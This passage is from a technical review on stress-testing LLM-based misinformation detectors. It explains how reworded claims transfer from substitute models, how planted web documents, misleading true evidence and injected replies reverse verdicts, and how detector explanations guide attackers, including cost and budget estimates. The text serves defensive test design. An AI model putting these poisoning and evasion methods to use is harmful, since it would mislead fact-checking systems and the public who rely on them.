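*Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) varied the LLM and the search source separately. The researchers had GPT-4o turn true news stories from March 2024 into false ones over several rounds, using scores and explanations from a practice detector. That detector also ran on GPT-4o and searched an archive of 811,000 news articles. They then gave the first-round and last-round stories to detectors built on five LLMs, once with the same archive and once with Google.

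They measured the chance that a detector would rate a random true story as more plausible than a random false one. Between the first and last rounds, this fell by 17.5 percentage points for the detector used for practice and by 11.7 to 13.9 points for the other four LLMs with the same archive. With Google instead of the archive, it fell by only 6.7 to 8.9 points for all five LLMs, including GPT-4o.

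The experiment doesn't settle whether a different search source protects a detector more than a different LLM does. These figures suggest that it does, but the detectors were also better with Google from the start. GPT-4o's chance of ranking a false story above a true one roughly doubled with both sources, from 17.6% to 35.1% with the archive and from 6.9% to 13.9% with Google.

The rewriting also changed the facts in each story, so the last-round stories may contain subtler falsehoods that are harder for any detector to catch. This could explain some of the apparent transfer. Testing rewordings of a fixed claim would avoid the problem.

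*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that different companies' LLMs share many mistakes. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. If the link with accuracy also holds for altered claims, attacks may transfer more easily as detectors improve.

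*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that an attack on one model would transfer to another.

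A substitute doesn't have to resemble the target. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), attacks prepared on three simple models transferred to every LLM tested. Logistic regression worked as well as a more complex substitute, with an average success rate of about 50%. Network traffic is very different from news, but the result is a reason to test simple substitutes before dismissing them.

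It may also be hard to predict which substitute will work best. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear relationship between an image model's robustness and how well attacks prepared on it transferred to other models. The comparison used about ten models and the correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

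### How to run a fair test

A transfer test should keep information about the target out of the preparation:

1. Choose the substitute using only what the attacker would know. If the operator keeps its LLM secret, a tester who knows which one it is should not pick the same model for that reason.
2. Prepare the texts on the substitute, apply the validity check, and then fix the list.
3. Submit each text to the target once. Submit the original claims too, to find out which ones the target already gets wrong. The originals are part of the measurement and don't count towards the attacker's budget.
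4. Submit some rewordings from the same program that it never tried on the substitute. The difference between the two success rates shows how much the practice helped.
5. Report the queries, money and time spent on practice separately from the queries to the target.

A lucky choice of substitute can make an attack look better than it is. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that, under a permissive test procedure for image classifiers, the choice of substitute alone could produce high transfer rates. A tester who tries five substitutes and reports only the best has used the target's replies to choose it. An attacker would need up to five queries per text to make the same choice.

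The report should also state the denominator of each rate. Suppose the target catches 100 false claims, the attacker gets rewordings of 40 past the substitute, and 12 of those 40 also pass the target. The transfer rate, which is needed for choosing a substitute, is 12 out of 40, or 30%. The attack success rate, which is needed for estimating how many claims will get through, is 12 out of 100, or 12%.

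### One submission per text

Batool and colleagues assumed that repeated posting would get an account blocked, so they had their attacker practise on a private classifier and submit each finished text to the target only once. At a limit of seven rejections per account, this would cut the number of accounts needed for the earlier campaign of 500 false claims from about 715 to about 72.

The experiment used LIAR, a collection of short statements that PolitiFact had rated. The substitutes were three simple classifiers, and the target was a small neural network. Five existing attack programs altered words or characters, averaging 21 to 104 queries per text when they practised on the substitutes and 14 to 114 when they attacked the target directly. Practice therefore moved most of the queries to a system the attacker controlled, but it did not make the search much shorter.

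The attacks transferred poorly. On average, between 42% and 54% of the texts fooled each substitute, but the target's accuracy fell by only 6.2 to 7.6 percentage points. The largest fall for any of the 15 combinations of program and substitute was 10 points. One program, which deletes words, fooled the substitutes on 71% of texts but reduced the target's accuracy by 3 points, so success against a substitute did not guarantee success against the target.

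The target was also a poor detector. Before the attack it was right 57% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss, so it had little accuracy to lose. None of the models was an LLM.

### DECEIVE-AFC

Ou and colleagues tested transfer between LLM-based fact-checking systems that search the web. They used 1,642 claims (817 positive and 825 negative) from MOCHEG, a fact-checking dataset, after removing those labelled "not enough information". They used an attack called DECEIVE-AFC to try to reverse correct verdicts in both directions.

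The substitute was GPT-4o-search-preview, a version of GPT-4o with web search, which returned a verdict and an explanation. One GPT-4o instance reworded each claim, and another compared how the substitute responded to the original and reworded versions. The program used this comparison to decide whether to stop, keep revising or change its approach. Each claim could go through up to ten rounds, so practice could take up to 16,420 queries on reworded claims, plus those on the originals. Automatic checks and human review of borderline cases were meant to exclude rewordings that changed the claim's meaning.

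The researchers then tested the altered claims on three target systems. HiSS splits a claim into parts and checks each one with a series of questions. LEMMA writes several search queries and adds the results to the LLM's reasoning. DEFAME chooses its tools and search depth for each claim.

The table also includes the most damaging of four character-level baselines, which disguise, swap or respell characters.

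| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy under DECEIVE-AFC | Reported success rate | Points lost to DECEIVE-AFC | Points lost to the strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 90.5% | 57.4% | 36.6% | 33.1 | Not reported |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 15.0 | 10.9 |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 25.0 | 8.1 |

The baselines' reported success rates ranged from 4.3% to 12.1%. One baseline garbled the text so badly that HiSS often refused to judge it, so Ou and colleagues left out that result. DECEIVE-AFC was more effective against every target, although its lead on LEMMA was only about four points. Ou and colleagues don't describe any practice for the baselines, which also make much cruder changes. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of practice from the benefit of having an LLM reword the whole claim. GPT-4o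 rewordings that had never gone through the substitute would have been a better baseline for that purpose.

Points lost are a safer basis for comparison than success rates, because it is unclear which claims the success rates are calculated over. The 36.6% success rate on the substitute equals the 33.1 points lost divided by the original accuracy of 90.5%, which suggests that it covers only claims the substitute had originally judged correctly. The baselines' success rates are closer to the points lost out of all claims.

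The attack succeeded about half as often on HiSS and LEMMA as on the substitute, and about 86% as often on DEFAME. These ratios are not transfer rates, because a rewording that failed on the substitute might still fool a target, and the paper doesn't report how many rewordings fooled both. A shared LLM or search engine could explain the higher success rate on DEFAME, but Ou and colleagues don't identify the LLM or search engine each target uses.

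The attack may also have caused different errors on different systems. The substitute's accuracy, calculated from the reported precision and recall, fell from 85% to 40% on positive claims and from 96% to about 75% on negative ones. Under the same attack, LEMMA judged about 80% of positive claims correctly but only 23% of negative ones. This comparison assumes that "positive" means the same thing in both sets of results.

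This matters to an attacker who only wants to get false claims past the detector. An attack could do that well on the substitute but mainly discredit true claims on the target, or the reverse. In either case, the pooled success rate would suggest that the attack had transferred.

The choice of claims may also affect how far the results generalise. Ou and colleagues say that the substitute often found a published fact-check containing the original claim and its verdict, which helps explain its 90.5% accuracy. A rewording might then succeed because the search no longer finds that article. A new claim, such as the one about Marlow Bay's hospital, may have no published fact-check.

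Chen and colleagues found signs of the same problem on Snopes, a fact-checking site. GPT-4o did worse on recent Snopes claims than on older ones, but adding Google results largely restored its near-perfect performance. Claims that appeared after a model was trained can therefore still be easy if someone has already published the answer. To test transfer on breaking news, a tester must either use claims that no fact-checker has covered or remove published fact-checks from the search results.

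### Why the ten-query results are not comparable

Although the success rates on the three targets look similar to the 20% to 40% that Bethany and colleagues reported with ten direct queries to modern systems, the two studies differ too much to show that practice helps an attacker about as much as ten queries. They attacked different targets, and Bethany and colleagues used 500 political statements, about 85% of them false, while Ou and colleagues used a larger and almost evenly balanced set.

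The two experiments also had different rules for a valid rewording. Both teams measured similarity with the same language model, but Bethany and colleagues accepted scores of at least 0.61, while Ou and colleagues required 0.85 during practice and 0.70 in the final evaluation. The teams also applied different checks alongside the score. A rewording could therefore count as a success in one experiment and be invalid in the other.

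A direct comparison would give three attackers the same claims, target and validity check. The first would have ten queries and no practice, the second would practise and then submit once, and the third would practise and then have ten queries. The third attacker's result would show whether practice makes a small query budget much more dangerous, which neither experiment tested.

### News questions with a false premise

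*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots with web search on questions about BBC News stories from February 2026. A different model, Gemini 3 Flash, inserted one subtle factual error into each question, such as the wrong person or date, without trying the questions on those four chatbots. Each chatbot answered 100 of the questions by choosing one of six options, including "insufficient information".

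| Chatbot | Correct answers | False detail flagged or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Guessing would get about 17% of answers right. On ordinary questions from the same BBC service, the four chatbots had scored between 88% and 96%. The attack needed no feedback from the tested chatbots and only one submission per question.

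But this is weaker evidence about misinformation detectors, because the chatbots had a different task. A question such as "How many patients did Marlow Bay move when it closed its only hospital?" assumes that the hospital closed, whereas a detector has to judge whether that claim is true. A chatbot that answers the question with a number might still reject the claim if asked about it directly, and the experiment didn't test this.

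The scoring also differs. Claude flagged or corrected the false detail in 78% of questions but chose the right option in only 46%, so in at least 32% it flagged or corrected the error and was still marked wrong. A detector's main task would be to identify the error, so the proportion of errors flagged is more relevant than accuracy, although both figures come from chatbots that nobody had asked to check a claim.

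The experiment also did not start with false claims that the chatbots had caught before the attack. Gemini 3 Flash changed the facts, so the results may show that small errors are hard to spot, rather than that clever wording hides errors a chatbot would normally catch. Suzgun and colleagues call the results, which are based on four days of English-language news, "suggestive probes". Someone testing a search chatbot as a detector should submit each falsehood both as a plain claim and as a premise, and report the results separately.

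### Interpreting a low transfer rate

If few texts transfer, the target withstood one particular attack, prepared on one particular substitute, with one submission per text. The target may be robust, the substitute may have been a poor choice, or the attack program may have exploited quirks that only the substitute had. A poor substitute may explain why Bethany and colleagues' word-level attacks did so badly, since the attacks were prepared on a classifier that couldn't search for evidence.

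A tester can distinguish some of these explanations by running the attack directly on the target. If the attack succeeds there but the texts developed on the substitute fail, the target is vulnerable and the substitute was a poor guide. If the direct attack also fails, the attack may be weak, and another might do better. A second transfer test, using a substitute with the same LLM and search engine as the target, would indicate how much the operator's secrecy about those components protects the target.

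The number of texts matters too. If none of 60 independent texts passes, the true success rate could still be almost 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an operator with 500 interchangeable false claims could expect to get about 25 past the detector by posting each one once.

Transfer results can go out of date even if the target doesn't change, because attackers can switch to a new public model whose mistakes are more like the target's. The operator should therefore repeat the test whenever a plausible new substitute appears, as well as when it updates the detector.

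## Test an attacker who reads explanations and plants evidence

An attacker facing an evidence-based detector can leave the claim unchanged and publish false documents for the detector to find. Someone who wants the Marlow Bay claim to pass could publish a page that looks like a local news report of the hospital's closure. The attacker's budget is now measured mainly in documents, although the attacker may also use a few queries to find out how the detector reached its original verdict.

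Planted evidence also lets an attacker target other people's statements. An attacker who can't reword the hospital's announcement that it only shut a ward for two weeks can still publish pages that contradict it, and a detector that relies on those pages may label the announcement false. The pages can affect every later check of the same claim, whoever submits it, until someone removes them or the detector stops retrieving them.

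### Getting a document retrieved and believed

A planted document has to be in the pool that the detector searches, the detector has to retrieve it, and the LLM has to believe it over the genuine evidence. For a single document, the chance of success is

P(in the pool) × P(retrieved, if in the pool) × P(verdict changes, if retrieved).

Suppose half of an attacker's pages reach the pool, the detector retrieves 60% of those, and half of the retrieved pages change the verdict. The attack then succeeds 15% of the time. An experiment that places the pages directly in the pool skips the first step and would measure a 30% success rate.

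Many detectors choose documents by comparing their meaning with that of a search query. PoisonedRAG, an attack on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, exploits this by using an LLM to write false texts that closely match the target question. In fact-checking, it builds each text around the whole claim, which suits an attack on a simple detector that searches for the claim as written.

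An agentic detector splits the claim into sub-questions and searches for each one. For the hospital claim, it might search for how many hospitals Marlow Bay has, what the hospital announced in March, and who first reported the closure. A page that only repeats that the hospital has closed is a poor match for these questions, so the detector is less likely to retrieve it. Even if the page leads to a wrong answer on one sub-question, correct answers to the others may still produce the right verdict.

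*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. With 8 planted documents for every 100 genuine ones, PoisonedRAG reversed 57.4% of a simple detector's correct verdicts. Splitting the claim reduced this to 42.4% and 45.3% in two agentic detectors.

### Eight documents per claim

He and colleagues then designed Fact2Fiction, an attack that also targets the sub-questions. An LLM predicts how the detector will split the claim, plans false answers that agree with one another, and writes short documents to support them. The attacker doesn't know the detector's LLM, retriever or instructions. They submit each claim once beforehand and read the verdict and the explanation, so a limit of ten queries per claim would not restrict them.

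The experiment used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim has its own collection of documents from Google Search, 823 on average. The targets were DEFAME, which Ou and colleagues also attacked, and InFact, which won a fact-checking competition in 2024. He and colleagues counted only claims that a detector had correctly labelled as supported or refuted before the attack, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. They planted about one to 132 texts per claim, or 0.1% to 16% of the number of genuine documents, each up to 30 words long.

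The table gives the share of verdicts that each attack completely reversed, from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round.

| Planted share | Documents per claim | PoisonedRAG on DEFAME | Fact2Fiction on DEFAME | PoisonedRAG on InFact | Fact2Fiction on InFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 8 | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| 2% | About 16 | 40.9% | 52.0% | 43.1% | 54.5% |
| 4% | About 33 | 45.0% | 58.4% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
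| 8% | About 66 | 42.4% | 63.6% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

A detector reads only the evidence it retrieves, so even a small share of planted documents can make up much of what it reads. At a planted share of 1%, Fact2Fiction's documents made up 65% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved and 25% of the evidence that InFact retrieved. The attack still succeeded slightly more often against InFact, so the amount of planted evidence a detector retrieves doesn't by itself determine how often the attack succeeds.

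The first eight planted documents also produce most of the effect. An operator with 4,000 documents and many interchangeable claims could plant eight for each of 500 claims and expect 210 to 230 reversals, if the detector had judged all the claims correctly beforehand. At 66 documents per claim, the same 4,000 would cover about 60 claims and produce fewer than 40 reversals. Someone who needs one particular claim to pass would instead plant as many documents as possible for it.

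Counting only complete reversals understates the damage when an attacker just wants a false claim to avoid the "refuted" label. If every wrong verdict counts as a success, including "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence", the attack succeeded on 55.8% of claims against DEFAME and 65.3% against InFact at the 1% share. These rates combine true and false claims, so they don't measure how often that attacker would succeed.

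Random variation may explain some of the reversals, because the LLMs ran at a setting that makes their answers vary and the main comparison has no repeat run without planted documents. The weakest attack planted only the claim itself or a denial of it. It reversed 15% to 20% of the two agentic detectors' verdicts, some perhaps by chance, and that share changed little as the number of planted documents grew.

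The detector's LLM also makes a large difference to the attack's success. The attack and the detectors both ran on GPT-4o-mini, but in a preprint of the same work, also called *FACT2FICTION*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DEFAME on other models while keeping the attack on GPT-4o-mini. At the 1% share, success fell from 42.4% to 24.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 25.5% with DeepSeek-V3, and the lead over PoisonedRAG shrank from about nine percentage points to between three and four. He and colleagues describe the attack as effective whatever the LLM, and it did still beat PoisonedRAG, but an operator who changed the model would have avoided about 40% of the reversals. Switching to either of two other retrievers made almost no difference. Using a stronger model for the attack raised success against the original DEFAME to 50.9%.

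The size of Fact2Fiction's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. For PoisonedRAG against DEFAME at the 1% share, the preprint reports 33.5% in the main results and 25.2% in the comparison of attackers' LLMs, apparently for the same set-up. If the gap comes from variation between runs, that variation is nearly as large as the lead. On InFact, the lead is 9.2 points in the text of both versions but 10.2 when calculated from the table.

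### What an explanation is worth to the attacker

An attacker can learn from a failed attempt by reading the detector's explanation, even when the verdict alone would not help. If the detector rejects the hospital claim and cites the hospital's notice, the attacker knows which document to contradict. If it cites a local news report instead, the attacker can plan differently.

Fact2Fiction uses the explanation in two ways. It writes false answers that contradict the detector's stated reasons, and it plants more documents for the sub-questions emphasized in the explanation. He and colleagues removed each use in turn, and the table shows how many percentage points the attack's success rate fell each time.

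| Detector and what the attack did without the explanation | 1% planted | 2% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, spread documents evenly | 7.8 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| DEFAME, wrote generic false answers | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| InFact, spread documents evenly | 12.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| InFact, wrote generic false answers | 2.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 6.6 |

Knowing where to put the documents matters most when there are few of them. On InFact at the 1% share, spreading the documents evenly cut the success rate from 46.0% to 33.6%, slightly below PoisonedRAG's 35.8%. At the 8% share, it cut the rate only from 59.9% to 56.9%. This is probably because the attack plans for up to ten sub-questions, so eight documents allow about one for each, and a detector that reads five documents per search can easily outweigh one false document with four genuine ones. With 66 documents, the attacker can cover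 every sub-question several times.

The retrieval figures support this explanation. At the 1% share, spreading the documents evenly hardly changed how much planted evidence InFact retrieved (25.4% to 24.8%). But the attacker could no longer concentrate that evidence on the questions that decided the verdict.

Using the explanation to write the false answers, by contrast, was worth 2.6 points on InFact with eight documents and 6.6 with 66, so richer feedback did not always lose value as the budget grew. Because every version of the attack still used the explanation in at least one of the two ways, the results don't show how well an attacker would do with the verdict alone. Adding the two losses would only give a guess, since each use may partly make up for the lack of the other. A tester can measure the difference directly by running the same attack with the verdict only, with the verdict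 and a list of sources, and with the full explanation.

The number of planted documents also needs checking. He and colleagues divide the budget among the sub-questions in proportion to their importance and round each share up. If ten sub-questions were equally important, a budget of eight would become ten documents. They say the smallest budget never exceeded one document per claim, so the program may apply a cap that the formula omits. With such small budgets, two extra documents could affect the comparison, so a report should state how many the attack actually planted.

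### The conflict with users' need for reasons

An operator could respond by hiding explanations, but posters and readers rely on them. Someone whose accurate post is labelled "false" needs to know why in order to contest it, and EU law requires platforms to explain many such restrictions. Readers also need the sources to decide whether to trust the verdict. If a detector calls the hospital's announcement false based on an unknown website that appeared last week, readers may recognise the planted page if they can see the citation.

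Hiding explanations would also offer limited protection. With 66 documents per claim, an attacker still reversed 57% to 60% of verdicts without either one of the two uses of the explanation on DEFAME, or without the guided allocation on InFact. With eight documents, the largest measured drop in the reversal rate was 12.4 points. An attacker could also get explanations from a substitute detector, as Ou and colleagues' attacker did when rewording claims. Two detectors that search the same web may well cite the same documents, although He and colleagues did not test whether another system's explanations would help.

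The case for withholding detail is therefore strongest when attackers can plant only a few documents and users have another way to contest a verdict. A public fact-checking service is unlikely to meet either condition, so it is safer for a test to assume that the attacker can read whatever an ordinary user can.

### Whether attackers can reach a detector through the open web

Ou and colleagues doubt that attackers can often control evidence on the open web. He and colleagues consider this realistic because AVeriTeC's documents come from almost 400,000 sources, including sites where users can publish. They disagree partly about what the attacker needs to do. Ou and colleagues have in mind someone who tampers with an evidence collection or a search index, which few people can do. He and colleagues assume that attackers can publish pages, which is much easier, but their experiment puts the pages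 straight into the collection. Neither team measured how often a published page reaches a detector.

Audits of chatbots with web search provide some evidence. Many concern the Pravda network, a group of websites, unrelated to the newspaper Pravda, that republish pro-Russian material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network had 150 sites, based on work by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The Czech article *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, from Centrum.cz, reported that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. At that rate, the 4,000 documents in the earlier calculation would take less than half a day, so an actor of this size can produce enough documents.

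The people behind the network may not be writing for chatbots. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers who call the practice "LLM grooming" wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence them. Lawfare separates deliberate seeding from cases where a false story spreads so widely that AI systems pick it up by accident. The difference matters for assigning blame, but a detector that retrieves a false page faces the same problem either way. Grooming can also mean getting false text into an LLM's training data, which would affect even a detector that never searches the web.

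Estimates of the effect vary widely. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had used obscure ones designed to get round safety filters, and had counted answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

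In their own test, they put 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots, with repeats from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support the claim, although about a third of the other 30 presented it as one side of conflicting reports. Nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers. Copilot must therefore have cited the network in roughly 30% of its answers, so the 8% average doesn't describe any of the four chatbots well.

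The German broadcaster NDR also found a small effect. According to Centrum.cz, chatbots cited the Pravda network in only two of NDR's 30 queries, even though the network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years. With so few queries, the true rate could be from about 1% to 22%.

Other audits found more. Desmarais (2025), in *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*, reports that in a test by ISD, a British think tank, almost one in five chatbot answers about Ukraine linked to Russian state sources. A link doesn't mean the chatbot endorsed the source. Another think tank, Demos, analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions, and published the results in July 2026. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used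 them without naming their origin, and 52% rebutted them.

The highest figures come from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study by a group that monitors disinformation. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, which researchers call data voids. Contested claims are not necessarily false.

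The choice of questions probably explains much of the variation. All 34 Pravda citations that Alyukov and colleagues recorded came from prompts about narrow claims, 14 from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from their own. They conclude that chatbots cite such sites because nothing better is available, not because anyone has manipulated the chatbots. They think ordinary users will rarely see these citations, since they require a very specific question on a poorly covered topic.

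Misinformation detectors, however, routinely face specific questions on poorly covered topics. Someone who invents a story that a small town's hospital has closed creates a data void, because no reliable outlet has had a reason to report that the hospital is open. If the attacker's pages are the only ones that mention the closure, they face little competition in a search. The low average from Alyukov and colleagues therefore gives little reassurance about new, local claims. GDI's 70% would greatly exaggerate the risk for a claim that many outlets have debunked. AVeriTeC's claims are closer to this widely covered kind, with hundreds of genuine documents each, so Fact2Fiction might need fewer than eight documents in a data void.

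The audits also measure what chatbots cite and repeat, not how often a planted page changes a verdict. An LLM might have repeated a page's claim even without the page. The best check would be to publish harmless test pages about an invented subject and see whether detectors retrieve them.

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the EU. It multiplies survey figures on who uses chatbots for news by the share of searches about Ukraine, the number of answers per visit, and the proportion of answers with Russian influence. An error in any of these carries through to the result, so the estimate is a poor basis for setting an attacker's success rate.

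### Planted pages and current search agents

In March 2026, a television programme ran something close to this test. It invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and spread fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then recommended the tracker. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as the motivation for a controlled experiment with ten LLM search agents, including several recent models.

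Their agents answered shopping questions by searching a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted pages that promoted invented brands. The planted pages came in three versions, ranging from bare assertions to pages with apparent test reports, certificates and customer feedback. With the most elaborate version and ordinary instructions, the ten agents recommended an invented brand in 32% to 69% of the cases where they had seen one on a planted page. The rate was 51.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 46.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models newer than those in the Fact2Fiction experiment are therefore still vulnerable to planted pages.

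These rates leave out questions for which the agent never found the relevant planted page. The percentages fit denominators of about 62 to 64, although each agent answered 120 questions per version, so the rates over all questions would be about half as high. Bi and colleagues report exposure and endorsement separately, which few fact-checking experiments do, so readers can tell whether an agent resists false pages or doesn't find them.

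With ordinary instructions, the agents searched for and read new evidence about the invented brand from a genuine page in only about 2% of exposed cases.

The results don't carry over directly to fact-checking. No genuine page contradicts an invented brand, so the task resembles a data void, and a weak recommendation such as "worth considering" counts as a success. An agent checking whether Marlow Bay's hospital has closed, however, has a definite claim to test and may find the hospital's notice. The results are therefore more informative about new claims with no coverage than about claims reliable sources have already addressed.

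Misleading evidence can also be true. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes an attack that gives search agents accurate information about a question close to the one they are answering. The agent then applies that information without checking that the details match. For example, an accurate report that a hospital in another town called Marlow closed in March could mislead a detector checking the Marlow Bay claim. Such a report falls outside the definition of planted evidence as false documents, and a detector that checked only whether each source was accurate would miss the problem. A test of evidence attacks should therefore include true but irrelevant documents.

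### Replies as planted evidence

Rumour detectors often use the replies to a post as well as the post, since people may question a false claim or correct it. Anyone with an account can usually reply, so an attacker can influence this evidence without getting a page into a search index.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) tested such an attack, HMIA-LLM, in *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting*. The detectors they attacked represent a discussion as a tree, with replies branching from the original post, and use a graph neural network to judge whether the post is a rumour. HMIA-LLM uses an LLM to write new messages and adds them to the tree, leaving the post and other people's replies unchanged. It doesn't need the detector's parameters or a well-chosen substitute detector. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on rumour detectors relied on these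 and so revealed little about robustness in practice. They report that HMIA-LLM reduced the performance of four detectors on three datasets.

The budget for this attack is measured in messages and the accounts that post them. If ten replies from ten new accounts were enough to change a verdict, verifying the accounts would cost about $1 in total at the average price for X. Unlike a web page, a reply appears immediately where the detector will look. However, platforms can look for groups of new accounts that reply to the same post, so the accounts may not last long.

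These targets are graph neural networks, so the experiment doesn't show how an LLM that reads the same discussion would respond. The attacker's access would be the same, however. BODEGA's rumour task gives its classifiers whole Twitter threads as text, and any detector that reads threads takes part of its input from strangers. A tester should let the attacker add a limited number of replies but not change the original post or other people's messages. The test should also fix when the detector reads the thread, because a later reading gives the attacker more time to add replies.

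## Check that each counted success keeps the claim intact

An attacker who plants documents or replies can leave the claim unchanged, but one who rewords a false claim may make it true, sometimes by adding only a word or two. Suppose a program changes the false claim "Marlow Bay closed its only hospital in March" to "Marlow Bay closed part of its only hospital in March". The hospital did shut one ward, so the new sentence is true. Most experiments compare the new verdict with the original claim's label, so they would count a correct verdict of "true" as a successful attack unless a validity check rejected the reworded claim.

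### Four checks on one altered claim

| Check | Question | Result for "closed part of its only hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| Same assertion | Does the text still make the original claim? | No, it claims a partial closure |
| Same true label | Is the text still false? | No, it is true |
| Natural language | Would a reader take it for ordinary writing? | Yes |
| Usefulness | Does it still serve the author's purpose with the intended audience? | Probably not if readers must believe that the hospital has gone, but perhaps if the author only wants them to distrust the health service |

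The first two checks can give different answers. If the program changes "March" to "April", it produces a different claim that is also false. A detector that passes the new claim has made an error, but the tester doesn't know whether the original claim could get past it. An operator who can use either claim might not care about the difference, so a tester can report such cases separately.

Small qualifications matter most for claims close to the line between true and false. In the PolitiFact data that Bethany and colleagues used, that line falls between "mostly false" and "half true". About a fifth of the 1,957 statements in the full dataset have one of these two ratings. A mild qualification could move such a statement across the line, and the detector would then be right to change its verdict.

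For some detectors, the correct label depends on style. In BODEGA's propaganda task, a sentence counts as non-credible if it uses a technique such as name-calling. The TREPAT article reports that LLMs often replaced crude or offensive wording with euphemisms, although TREPAT's filters removed most of these texts. If a rewrite removes the insult from a sentence, the sentence may no longer be propaganda, even if its facts are unchanged.

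Checking the label also takes more work for factual claims than for opinions. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) had people classify film reviews before and after an attack, and their accuracy was only 2% lower on the altered reviews. Readers can tell from a review alone whether its author liked the film, but to check an altered claim that a hospital closed, someone has to compare it with evidence.

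### How the attack studies checked their texts

Researchers who test rewording attacks have used very different checks. The table includes InCrediblAE, the 2024 competition whose entries included BeamAttack. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its rules.

| Experiment | Automatic checks | What people judged | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
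| Ten-query attack | Two similarity thresholds, plus LLM judges of meaning and coherence | 200 pairs of claims, to set the thresholds | Nobody judged the successful attacks |
| DECEIVE-AFC | Similarity and logical consistency, with looser limits in the final scoring | Borderline cases in the final scoring | No figures for how many cases people reviewed or rejected |
| TREPAT | Similarity scores without a minimum | 350 originals, each with two altered versions | The judges chose the better version, which may still have been invalid |
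| InCrediblAE | Similarity scores without a minimum | 600 successful attacks | One task and one classifier |

The abstract of *CAMOUFLAGE*, the earlier account of the ten-query attack, says that human evaluation studies validated the meaning and coherence of the attack's texts. The only human study in the article set the thresholds for the validity check. Three graduate students judged 200 pairs of original and reworded claims, which the team had kept separate from the main experiment. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 article that this evaluation did not cover the successful attacks, so nobody measured how often the check was wrong about the texts behind the published success rates.

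The students agreed perfectly on coherence but less well on meaning, where their Fleiss' kappa was 0.610, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If they had marked half the pairs as equivalent, that kappa would mean that two students disagreed on about one pair in five. Their instructions were also to ignore differences in "level of detail". A student could reasonably take that to include the words "part of" in the hospital claim, even though those words change whether the claim is true.

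*CAMOUFLAGE* reports that the combined checks accepted no rewording that the students had rejected. This is limited evidence, because the team had chosen the thresholds on the same 200 pairs to avoid such errors, and the number of accepted pairs must have been small. The team divided the pairs into 64 groups by similarity scores and the LLM judges' decisions, then took up to three from each. Only 16 groups contained pairs that both LLM judges had approved, so at most 48 pairs could have passed every check. These numbers are approximate, since the procedure yields at most 192 pairs rather than the reported 200. Even with no errors among 48 accepted pairs, the true share of invalid texts could be about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and with fewer accepted pairs it could be higher.

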